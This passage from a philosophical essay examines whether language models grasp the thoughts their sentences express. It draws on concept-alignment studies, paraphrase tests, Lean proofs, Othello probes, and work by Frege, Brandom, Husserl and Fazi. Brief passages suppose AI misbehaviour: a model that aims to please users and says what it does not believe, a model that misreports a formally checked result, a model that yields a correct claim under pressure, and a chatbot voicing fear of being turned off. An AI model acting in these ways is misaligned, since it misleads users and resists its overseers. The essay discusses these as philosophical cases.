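Another experiment used an open-ended task, in which models listed four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensing and moving, feelings and inner states, social life, and verbal association. They then compared how often each category came up for each word. The best model's correlation with people was only 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. The models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings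 than people did, and larger models were not reliably better.

The most serious doubt about this result is that the words came from a German study and the models worked with English translations. But a further experiment with 236 abstract words gave almost the same result, 0.33 against 0.91. Another language model sorted the answers into categories, but when human coders re-sorted the answers of three models, the correlation changed by only 0.014 on average.

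So the newer models link justice strongly to morality or emotion when asked about the connection, but their answers do not otherwise include such links, as people's do. This may reveal how their concepts are organised. It may also reflect how developers train them to answer, since a model trained to give informative replies might respond to a request about "justice" with something like a dictionary entry. Either way, the result concerns the associations a word brings up, which may differ widely between people who share a thought.

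Agreement on single ratings can also hide differences in structure. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compares human and model ratings of sentences that include sarcasm and recent slang. GPT-4's ratings of individual sentences typically correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.90. But models matched people's patterns of similarity among the sentences less closely than people matched one another's.

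### Whether different models converge

If two models with different designs arrange their concepts in the same way, something outside them might explain it. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis". Loyola and colleagues summarise it as the claim that models converge on a shared structure even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. The proposed reason is that texts and pictures contain information about the same world, so systems that become good at predicting either will come to represent that world in similar ways.

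Translation without a dictionary offers some support. Kawakita and colleagues report that the method that matched colours has also matched word vectors from different languages. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate between the vector spaces of different text models without showing it any pairs of vectors that represent the same text. This would be impossible if the models arranged their vectors in unrelated ways.

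However, models can resemble one another because developers train many of them on much the same text, rather than because they capture the structure of the world. Such models can agree even where the text is wrong. The colour results fit this explanation. In the six models that Loyola and colleagues examined, the scores for similarity between languages lay between 0.56 and 0.71 at layer zero, well above the scores for similarity to LAB. By the last layer, the between-language scores had fallen to between 0.29 and 0.56. The researchers conclude that the models share a geometry of colour language more than one of colour itself.

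Experiments with abstract nouns support the same conclusion. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people. If these models are converging, they are converging on an arrangement of concepts that differs from the human one.

Image models vary in how well they match human judgements. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) applied the label-free method to people's judgements of 1,854 objects. Models trained with CLIP, a method that teaches them to pair pictures with captions, matched people well, both object by object and in broad groups. Models trained on pictures without captions matched them poorly. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compared sixteen networks with human judgements of colour, and the results suggested that CLIP came closest. If the world's structure were enough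 to produce convergence, captions should matter less. People's descriptions seem to contribute something, perhaps by marking which differences people care about.

The measurements are also open to dispute. Loyola and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity score can give different results from other scores, and that altering a network's vectors can change the score without changing the network's behaviour. Successful translation is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the score, but it does not settle what the models' words refer to, because a program could also translate without error between the models trained on Earth's and Twin Earth's books.

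### The same question in other words

A model that attaches the same content to a sentence and its translation should treat the two alike. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, tested this with a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. They asked it a question in English, had it paraphrase the question or translate it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, and then asked it the new version. Because the model wrote the new version itself, they did not have to assume that it treated the two sentences as having the same meaning.

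They borrowed the idea from Frege's distinction between sense and reference, though loosely, as they admit. A sentence and its paraphrase may share a sense or only a truth-value. For simple facts, sharing either one is enough to require the same answer.

GPT-3.5 often gave different answers to a question and to its own paraphrase of that question. When asked in English who won bronze in the women's Olympic downhill in 1988, it named Brigitte Oertli, but when given its paraphrase, it named Karin Dedler. On questions about Olympic downhill medals, its answers to the original and the paraphrase agreed 61.5% of the time. Chance variation explains only part of the disagreement, because its answers agreed 88.9% of the time when the researchers repeated the original question word for word.

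GPT-3.5 may still have attached the same content to each wording. A person can understand two wordings of a question about a skier and remember the skier's name only when asked one of them. In a task from the same study that depends less on memory, GPT-3.5 judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Its judgments in English and German agreed only 51.2% of the time. This is more direct evidence that a sentence's inferential role changed with the language. But GPT-3.5 also did badly at the task in English, and GPT-4 did much better, so the instructions may have confused GPT-3.5 in particular.

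Repeating the test on a stronger model would take some care, because a model that answers every question correctly in both languages will be consistent even if it learned the English and German answers separately. A shared mistake is more revealing, since answers learned separately would be unlikely to contain the same error. To explain their method, Ohmer and colleagues give the example of a model that names Marrakesh instead of Rabat as the capital of Morocco in both English and German.

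## Whether a language model grasps the thoughts it expresses

An atlas whose English and German editions both named Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco would be consistent, but it would not believe anything about Morocco or grasp the thoughts that its sentences express to readers. A language model's sentences could likewise have public meaning, and its concepts could be arranged much like ours, without the model thinking anything.

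Unlike an atlas, a language model can answer new questions with sentences nobody has written before. There is no agreement on what more it would need in order to think. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. A model might need to behave in ways that make the most sense if we take it to have beliefs. Or it might need to have internal states that represent the world and guide what it does, to be able to answer for its claims, or to think them through consciously.

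### A proof that a program can check

In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical work by one of its models in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The work includes proofs for Lean, a program that checks theorems and proofs written in a formal language. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

A much simpler theorem shows what this involves. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The theorem holds for *n* = 1. If it holds for some number *n*, adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, brings the total to *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². So it holds for the next number too, and for every number after that.

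Whether Lean accepts a proof does not depend on who or what wrote it, or on what it felt like to write. Frege and Husserl would have expected this, since they distinguished the standards a proof must meet from the causes that produce it. But for the same reason, Lean's acceptance of a proof does not show that the person or model that wrote it understood the theorem.

Lean also cannot check whether a formal theorem means what its author wanted to prove. When Lean subtracts one counting number from another, the result never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 = 0. Suppose a model writes the odd numbers as 2*k* − 1 but mistakenly starts from *k* = 0 instead of *k* = 1. Lean will accept a correct proof that the terms from *k* = 0 to *n* add up to *n*², because it counts the extra term as 0. If the model then reports this result in ordinary notation, the report is false. For *n* = 3, the sum is −1 + 1 +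 3 + 5, which is 8, not 9.

### What makes the best sense of its behaviour

In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out what a stranger believes, wants and means from the stranger's behaviour alone. Daniel Dennett later used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Goldstein and Levinstein call views of this kind "interpretationism". On these views, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by beliefs and desires, and its inner workings do not directly matter.

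Beliefs explain behaviour only together with desires. Tomasz's belief that it is raining explains his taking an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry. So to have beliefs, a language model must not only print true sentences but also act in ways that would promote some goal if its beliefs were true.

Chatbots act mostly by producing text, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why someone who could act only through text should lack beliefs. Some of their evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the second player's part. It may have been using what it had learned about that player's position, or the earlier exchange may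 simply have made a generous offer a more likely continuation of the text.

The main objection is that models are unstable. A small change to a prompt can change what a model does, as when GPT-3.5 gave different answers to its own paraphrases. If Tomasz took his umbrella when told "It's raining" but left it at home when told "There's rain", it would be hard to say what he believed about the weather.

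Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem the model wrote in another conversation. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. The second reply weakens the behavioural evidence, because the model's statements would then be a poor guide to its beliefs. They leave the question open, and they still call the evidence inconclusive in the 2026 version of their paper.

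In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) are much less cautious. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a request for the capital of France. They combine these with assumptions about how mental states are connected to argue that it also has beliefs, desires and knowledge. They deny that this argument depends on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays.

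Cappelen and Dever also describe two fallacies in arguments against machine minds. The first is to conclude that a model is *just* a text predictor because it predicts text. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. The second is to treat poor performance as evidence that a model has no mind. Small children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

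They are right about both fallacies, but rebutting bad reasons to deny that a model understands does not give us a good reason to think that it does. Their positive case depends on their opening claim that people who say "ChatGPT understands questions" are neither speaking loosely nor pretending. Even if that is true, people can mean something literally and be wrong, as they once were when they said that the Sun moved round the Earth.

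Behaviour might also have the wrong kind of cause. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass any test of that length, but only by looking up replies that its programmers had written. The list would be too long for such a machine to exist in practice. But if we would deny that the machine thinks, then whether a system thinks depends partly on what happens inside it.

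A model might have memorised the proof of the theorem about odd numbers, since it is in many textbooks. There is better evidence that the model grasps the theorem if it can use it to add the odd numbers from 1 to 199 and get 10,000, does not apply it to even numbers, and detects that its mistaken report gives 9 where the sum is 8. If the theorem were new, the model would be less likely to have memorised the whole proof, but the same questions about how it uses the theorem would remain.

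### States inside the model

A second view, representationalism, requires a thinker to have internal states that represent the world and play the right part in causing what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions for representation from different theories:

1. The state carries information about what it represents.
2. The state helps cause the system's behaviour.
3. The system uses the state in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
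4. Relations among the system's states match relations among the things they represent.
5. A process of selection, such as evolution, gave the state its function.

Their main example is a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its training data was lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

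This shows that the activity carried information about the board, but the model might not have used it. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activity and compute the board itself. So the researchers altered the activity to correspond to a different board, for example by changing a black piece to white, and the model then predicted moves that suited the altered board. The model also did equally well on games with an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training, which counts against the idea that it had memorised games.

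Larger models provide similar evidence. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that simple probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of Llama-2 models, which had learned from text. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, these patterns persisted when the prompts varied. But as with Othello, a successful probe does not by itself show that the model uses the information.

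The fifth condition is more controversial. Training keeps changes to a model's weights that reduce its errors, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this is enough like natural selection to give internal states a function. In response to doubts like Grindrod's about whether such a function could be directed at the world, they suggest that tracking the world may be a good way to predict words, much as understanding physics helps someone complete a sentence in a physics textbook.

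They conclude that language models have robust internal representations. The Othello experiments support this for one small model but do not establish what its internal states are about, because a game with the same structure but red and green pieces would produce the same lists of moves.

Representing something is also different from believing it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system does not tell us whether it is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we find a complete proposition, the system could believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it. For example, the usual proof that no fraction equals the square root of 2 begins by supposing that one does. Someone who found this supposition inside a model and mistook it for a belief would get the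 model's view exactly wrong. Frege's distinction between grasping a thought and judging it true applies here too.

Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", or keeping a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, a log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, and the new goal of making that move. An ideal log would also show which attitudes were the reasons for others.

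Existing methods fall well short of this. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and disrupted its processing so that it no longer continued with "Paris". They then restored parts of the original activity to find which ones brought the answer back. By changing the weights in one important layer, they made the model continue with "Rome" and advise people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But Chalmers reports that the change was fragile, since the model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Researchers using such methods also choose in advance which propositions to look for, so they can miss attitudes that nobody expects.

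Chalmers uses the term "generalized propositional attitudes" for a broader class of states that need not belong to a mind. Even a thermostat has them, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. Researchers can therefore study a model's goals without first settling whether it has a mind. But finding such states in a model does not show that the model grasps thoughts, unless we are willing to say that a thermostat grasps them too.

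On the representational view, whether a model understands the theorem about odd numbers depends partly on how it does arithmetic. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network learning to add as on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. At first it got the sums in its training data right but did badly on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After much more training it also did well on new sums, and the researchers found that it was now placing the numbers on a circle and adding them as rotations. If a model added odd numbers by an equally general method, and that method guided its answers about the theorem, that would be much better evidence of understanding than the finished proof.

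### Whether it can answer for what it says

Under Brandom's condition, a model asserts the theorem only if it takes on a commitment that it must be able to defend with reasons or else give up. A model that merely printed the theorem would not be asserting it, just as the parrot that squawks "That's red" asserts nothing.

A good test is to show the model that its mistaken report gives 9 where the sum is 8. A speaker who understood the problem would withdraw the report, say that the sum should have started from *k* = 1, and correct any later results that relied on it. Withdrawing the claim is not enough to show understanding, because some speakers agree with whoever objects, so the test also needs bad objections. If the model also gave up the correct theorem when a user merely insisted that it was false, it would be responding to pressure rather than to reasons.

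Grace Helton has argued for a related condition, that believers must be able to change their beliefs in response to strong evidence against them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a language model might meet this condition even though its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, because it can still learn from what a user tells it during a conversation. So it might have beliefs in its temporary activity, even if the information stored in its weights cannot change.

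The main objection is that a commitment has to last. A model may apologise when Ruth points out a mistake, then make the same mistake with Tomasz an hour later. A person who did this would seem not to have taken back the claim. But people with severe amnesia can still make assertions and defend them for as long as they remember what they said. Developers can also give a system memory that lasts between conversations, so the objection counts against some designs more than others.

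It is also unclear who would be answerable for a model's claims. People who publish a false theorem can lose their reputation, which gives them a reason to be careful. A model has nothing obviously comparable to lose, and at present people are more likely to blame its developers or users. Brandom holds that having a commitment depends partly on how others treat the speaker, so a model could become answerable if people began to hold it responsible. But this treatment alone cannot be enough, because holding an atlas responsible for a misprint would not make it assert anything. The speaker must also be able to keep track of what follows from its claims and what counts against them. A model could have this ability before anyone held it responsible.

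### Whether anyone has thought it through

Husserl used "reactivating" a theorem to mean thinking it through until one sees why it is true, which takes more than checking a proof. Tomasz might check every line of the algebra about odd numbers and still find the result surprising. He might then draw a three-by-three square of dots and add seven more in an L-shape along two sides, making a four-by-four square. The next L-shape needs nine dots and the one after that needs eleven, so he can see why adding the next odd number always gives the next square.

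If grasping a thought requires an experience like this, or at least the conscious meaning that such an experience fulfils, a model without consciousness cannot grasp the theorem. A correct proof is no evidence that the model has the experience. A good explanation using dots is no evidence either, because the model may have learned it from people who had the experience.

What models say about their experiences is just as hard to use as evidence. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs gave GPT-3 a question about strange or unfamiliar experiences from a survey on the Covid pandemic. It replied that it had felt more anxious and had been having intrusive thoughts about the virus. The answer looks like an ordinary participant's, although GPT-3 had not lived through a pandemic. They conclude that convincing talk about experience does not require experience.

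The main objection to requiring reactivation is that it is too demanding, and Husserl himself did not expect it of working geometers. A mathematician who relies on a long proof she has never worked through can still know what the theorem says, draw conclusions from it and doubt it. So seeing why a theorem is true is better understood as an especially good way of grasping it than as a requirement for grasping it. The weaker requirement of *some* conscious act of meaning avoids this objection. But Husserl assumed this requirement without proving it, and the Chinese Room argument does not prove it either.

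### Patterns that belong to everyone

Durt and colleagues deny that language models understand, because they think patterns in human language better explain why models write so well. These patterns include common phrases, familiar ways of telling a story and associations between ideas, and they carry much of the meaning that words have in people's lives. A model trained on enough text can recombine them into something that makes sense to readers, without having a mind. This argument does not assume that a program could never understand anything.

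They compare this to making a collage from pieces of existing pictures. We speak partly in this way too, which is why it can be hard to tell a mechanical collage from a thoughtful one. They also compare language to a glove shaped by many hands. When a model writes, we seem to see a living hand, but they say the glove is empty and moved electronically.

This explanation of the model's abilities competes with understanding, so it is not the "just an X" fallacy. It works well for the answer about the pandemic, where clichés are enough and readers supply the rest. One of their own examples is a chatbot that said it was deeply afraid of being turned off, a claim they trace to a familiar theme in science fiction.

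The explanation works less well for a new proof. Durt and colleagues stress that readers fill in missing context, but Lean rejects any proof with a gap, however plausible it sounds. Recombining familiar phrases would rarely produce a long proof that passes. Durt and colleagues were also writing about models of the GPT-3 generation, before developers used rewards for correct answers in mathematics so heavily.

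Durt and colleagues could reply that mathematicians have public patterns of reasoning as well as public phrases, and that a model recombines those. This may be true, but then the explanation no longer clearly rules out understanding. A student who learns standard methods of proof and combines them to solve a new problem also relies on public patterns, and her teacher would normally count this as evidence that she understands them. She would still differ from the model in everything she does with numbers besides writing about them, such as counting coins or sharing out sweets. Durt and colleagues are right that text records only part of how people use language.

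### A unity without a self

If Ruth thinks only of Venus and Tomasz thinks only of planets, neither of them has thought that Venus is a planet. To think that, one thinker has to bring the parts together. Immanuel Kant argued that experience and knowledge require this kind of unity, which he connected with the thought "I think". The question for a language model is whether anything brings its representations together in the same way.

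In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi (2025) argues that a language model brings its representations together into a structure with its own coherence, which she calls a "world within", but that what unifies them is not a self. She reads Kant's "subject" as a formal condition for knowledge rather than a particular person, so it need not be human. She does not attribute self-awareness to the structure, and she leaves open whether models understand anything.

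Fazi's view allows models to have a unity that an atlas lacks, since an atlas does not combine its sentences to answer new questions. But it also separates models from the world people share. She holds that models do not try to refer to that world, and that their inventions are errors only from a human point of view. For the model, she writes, its outputs are "true insofar as coherent with its encodings".

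Fazi is replying to Shane Denson, who objects that we could not recognise a model's statements as errors unless they concerned a world we share with it. She answers that people and models can exchange text without exchanging its meaning. The mistaken report about odd numbers is a problem for this answer, because −1 + 1 + 3 + 5 is 8 even if the report fits perfectly with the rest of the model's representations. As with truth relative to a species, it is unclear what "true for the model" adds to saying that the model is disposed to produce the report. If the report has its ordinary public meaning, it is false. If it has some private meaning, the model has neither made a mistake about odd numbers nor proved anything about them.

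The structure Fazi describes might give a model coherent contents without making it a thinker. Whether that structure is enough for thinking depends on whether thinking needs a subject in more than the formal sense. Frege's account of grasping suggests that it does, but he was describing human thinkers and did not prove that every thinker must be like them.

### Whose belief it would be

Suppose Tomasz asks a model to write a conversation between an astronomer who thinks the Earth moves and one who thinks it stands still. The model writes a convincing case for each. If its sentences express beliefs, it is unclear whose beliefs they are.

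Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that each conversation might produce a separate agent, but both astronomers appear in the same conversation. If that agent believed everything they said, it would believe that the Earth both moves and stands still. If each character were a separate thinker, a model would create a new thinker whenever it wrote dialogue for a new character, and by the same reasoning the characters in a novel would seem to be thinkers too.

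Comparing the model with the novelist is more natural. A novelist can write a speech she disagrees with, and we find out what she believes from what she says and does when she is not writing fiction. It is harder to know when a model is speaking for itself. Developers train it to answer as a helpful assistant, but the assistant might be another character that appears far more often than the others.

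If the same internal state marked "The Earth moves" as true while the model was writing both speeches, we would have some reason to attribute a belief to the model rather than to either astronomer. The state would also have to guide what the model did when it was not playing a part. Researchers have reported that models distinguish truth from falsehood internally, but Goldstein and Levinstein note that critics, including Levinstein himself in work with Daniel Herrmann, have found flaws in those studies.

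In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein say that questions about representation concern the model first, while questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot built on it. If they are right, the thing that represents the theorem about odd numbers might not be quite the same as the thing that defends it in conversation.

Suppose Ruth asks the model for a lesson in which a pupil starts the sum from *k* = 0 and a teacher finds the mistake. The model writes both parts, so the pupil's error is no evidence that it misunderstands the sum. It may need to know the right answer to write a believable wrong one. The teacher's correction is better evidence of what the model understands, but the model could also be reproducing a pattern from the many lessons in its training text. To find out more, Ruth would have to stop the lesson, change the problem and see whether the model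 could still tell which character was right.
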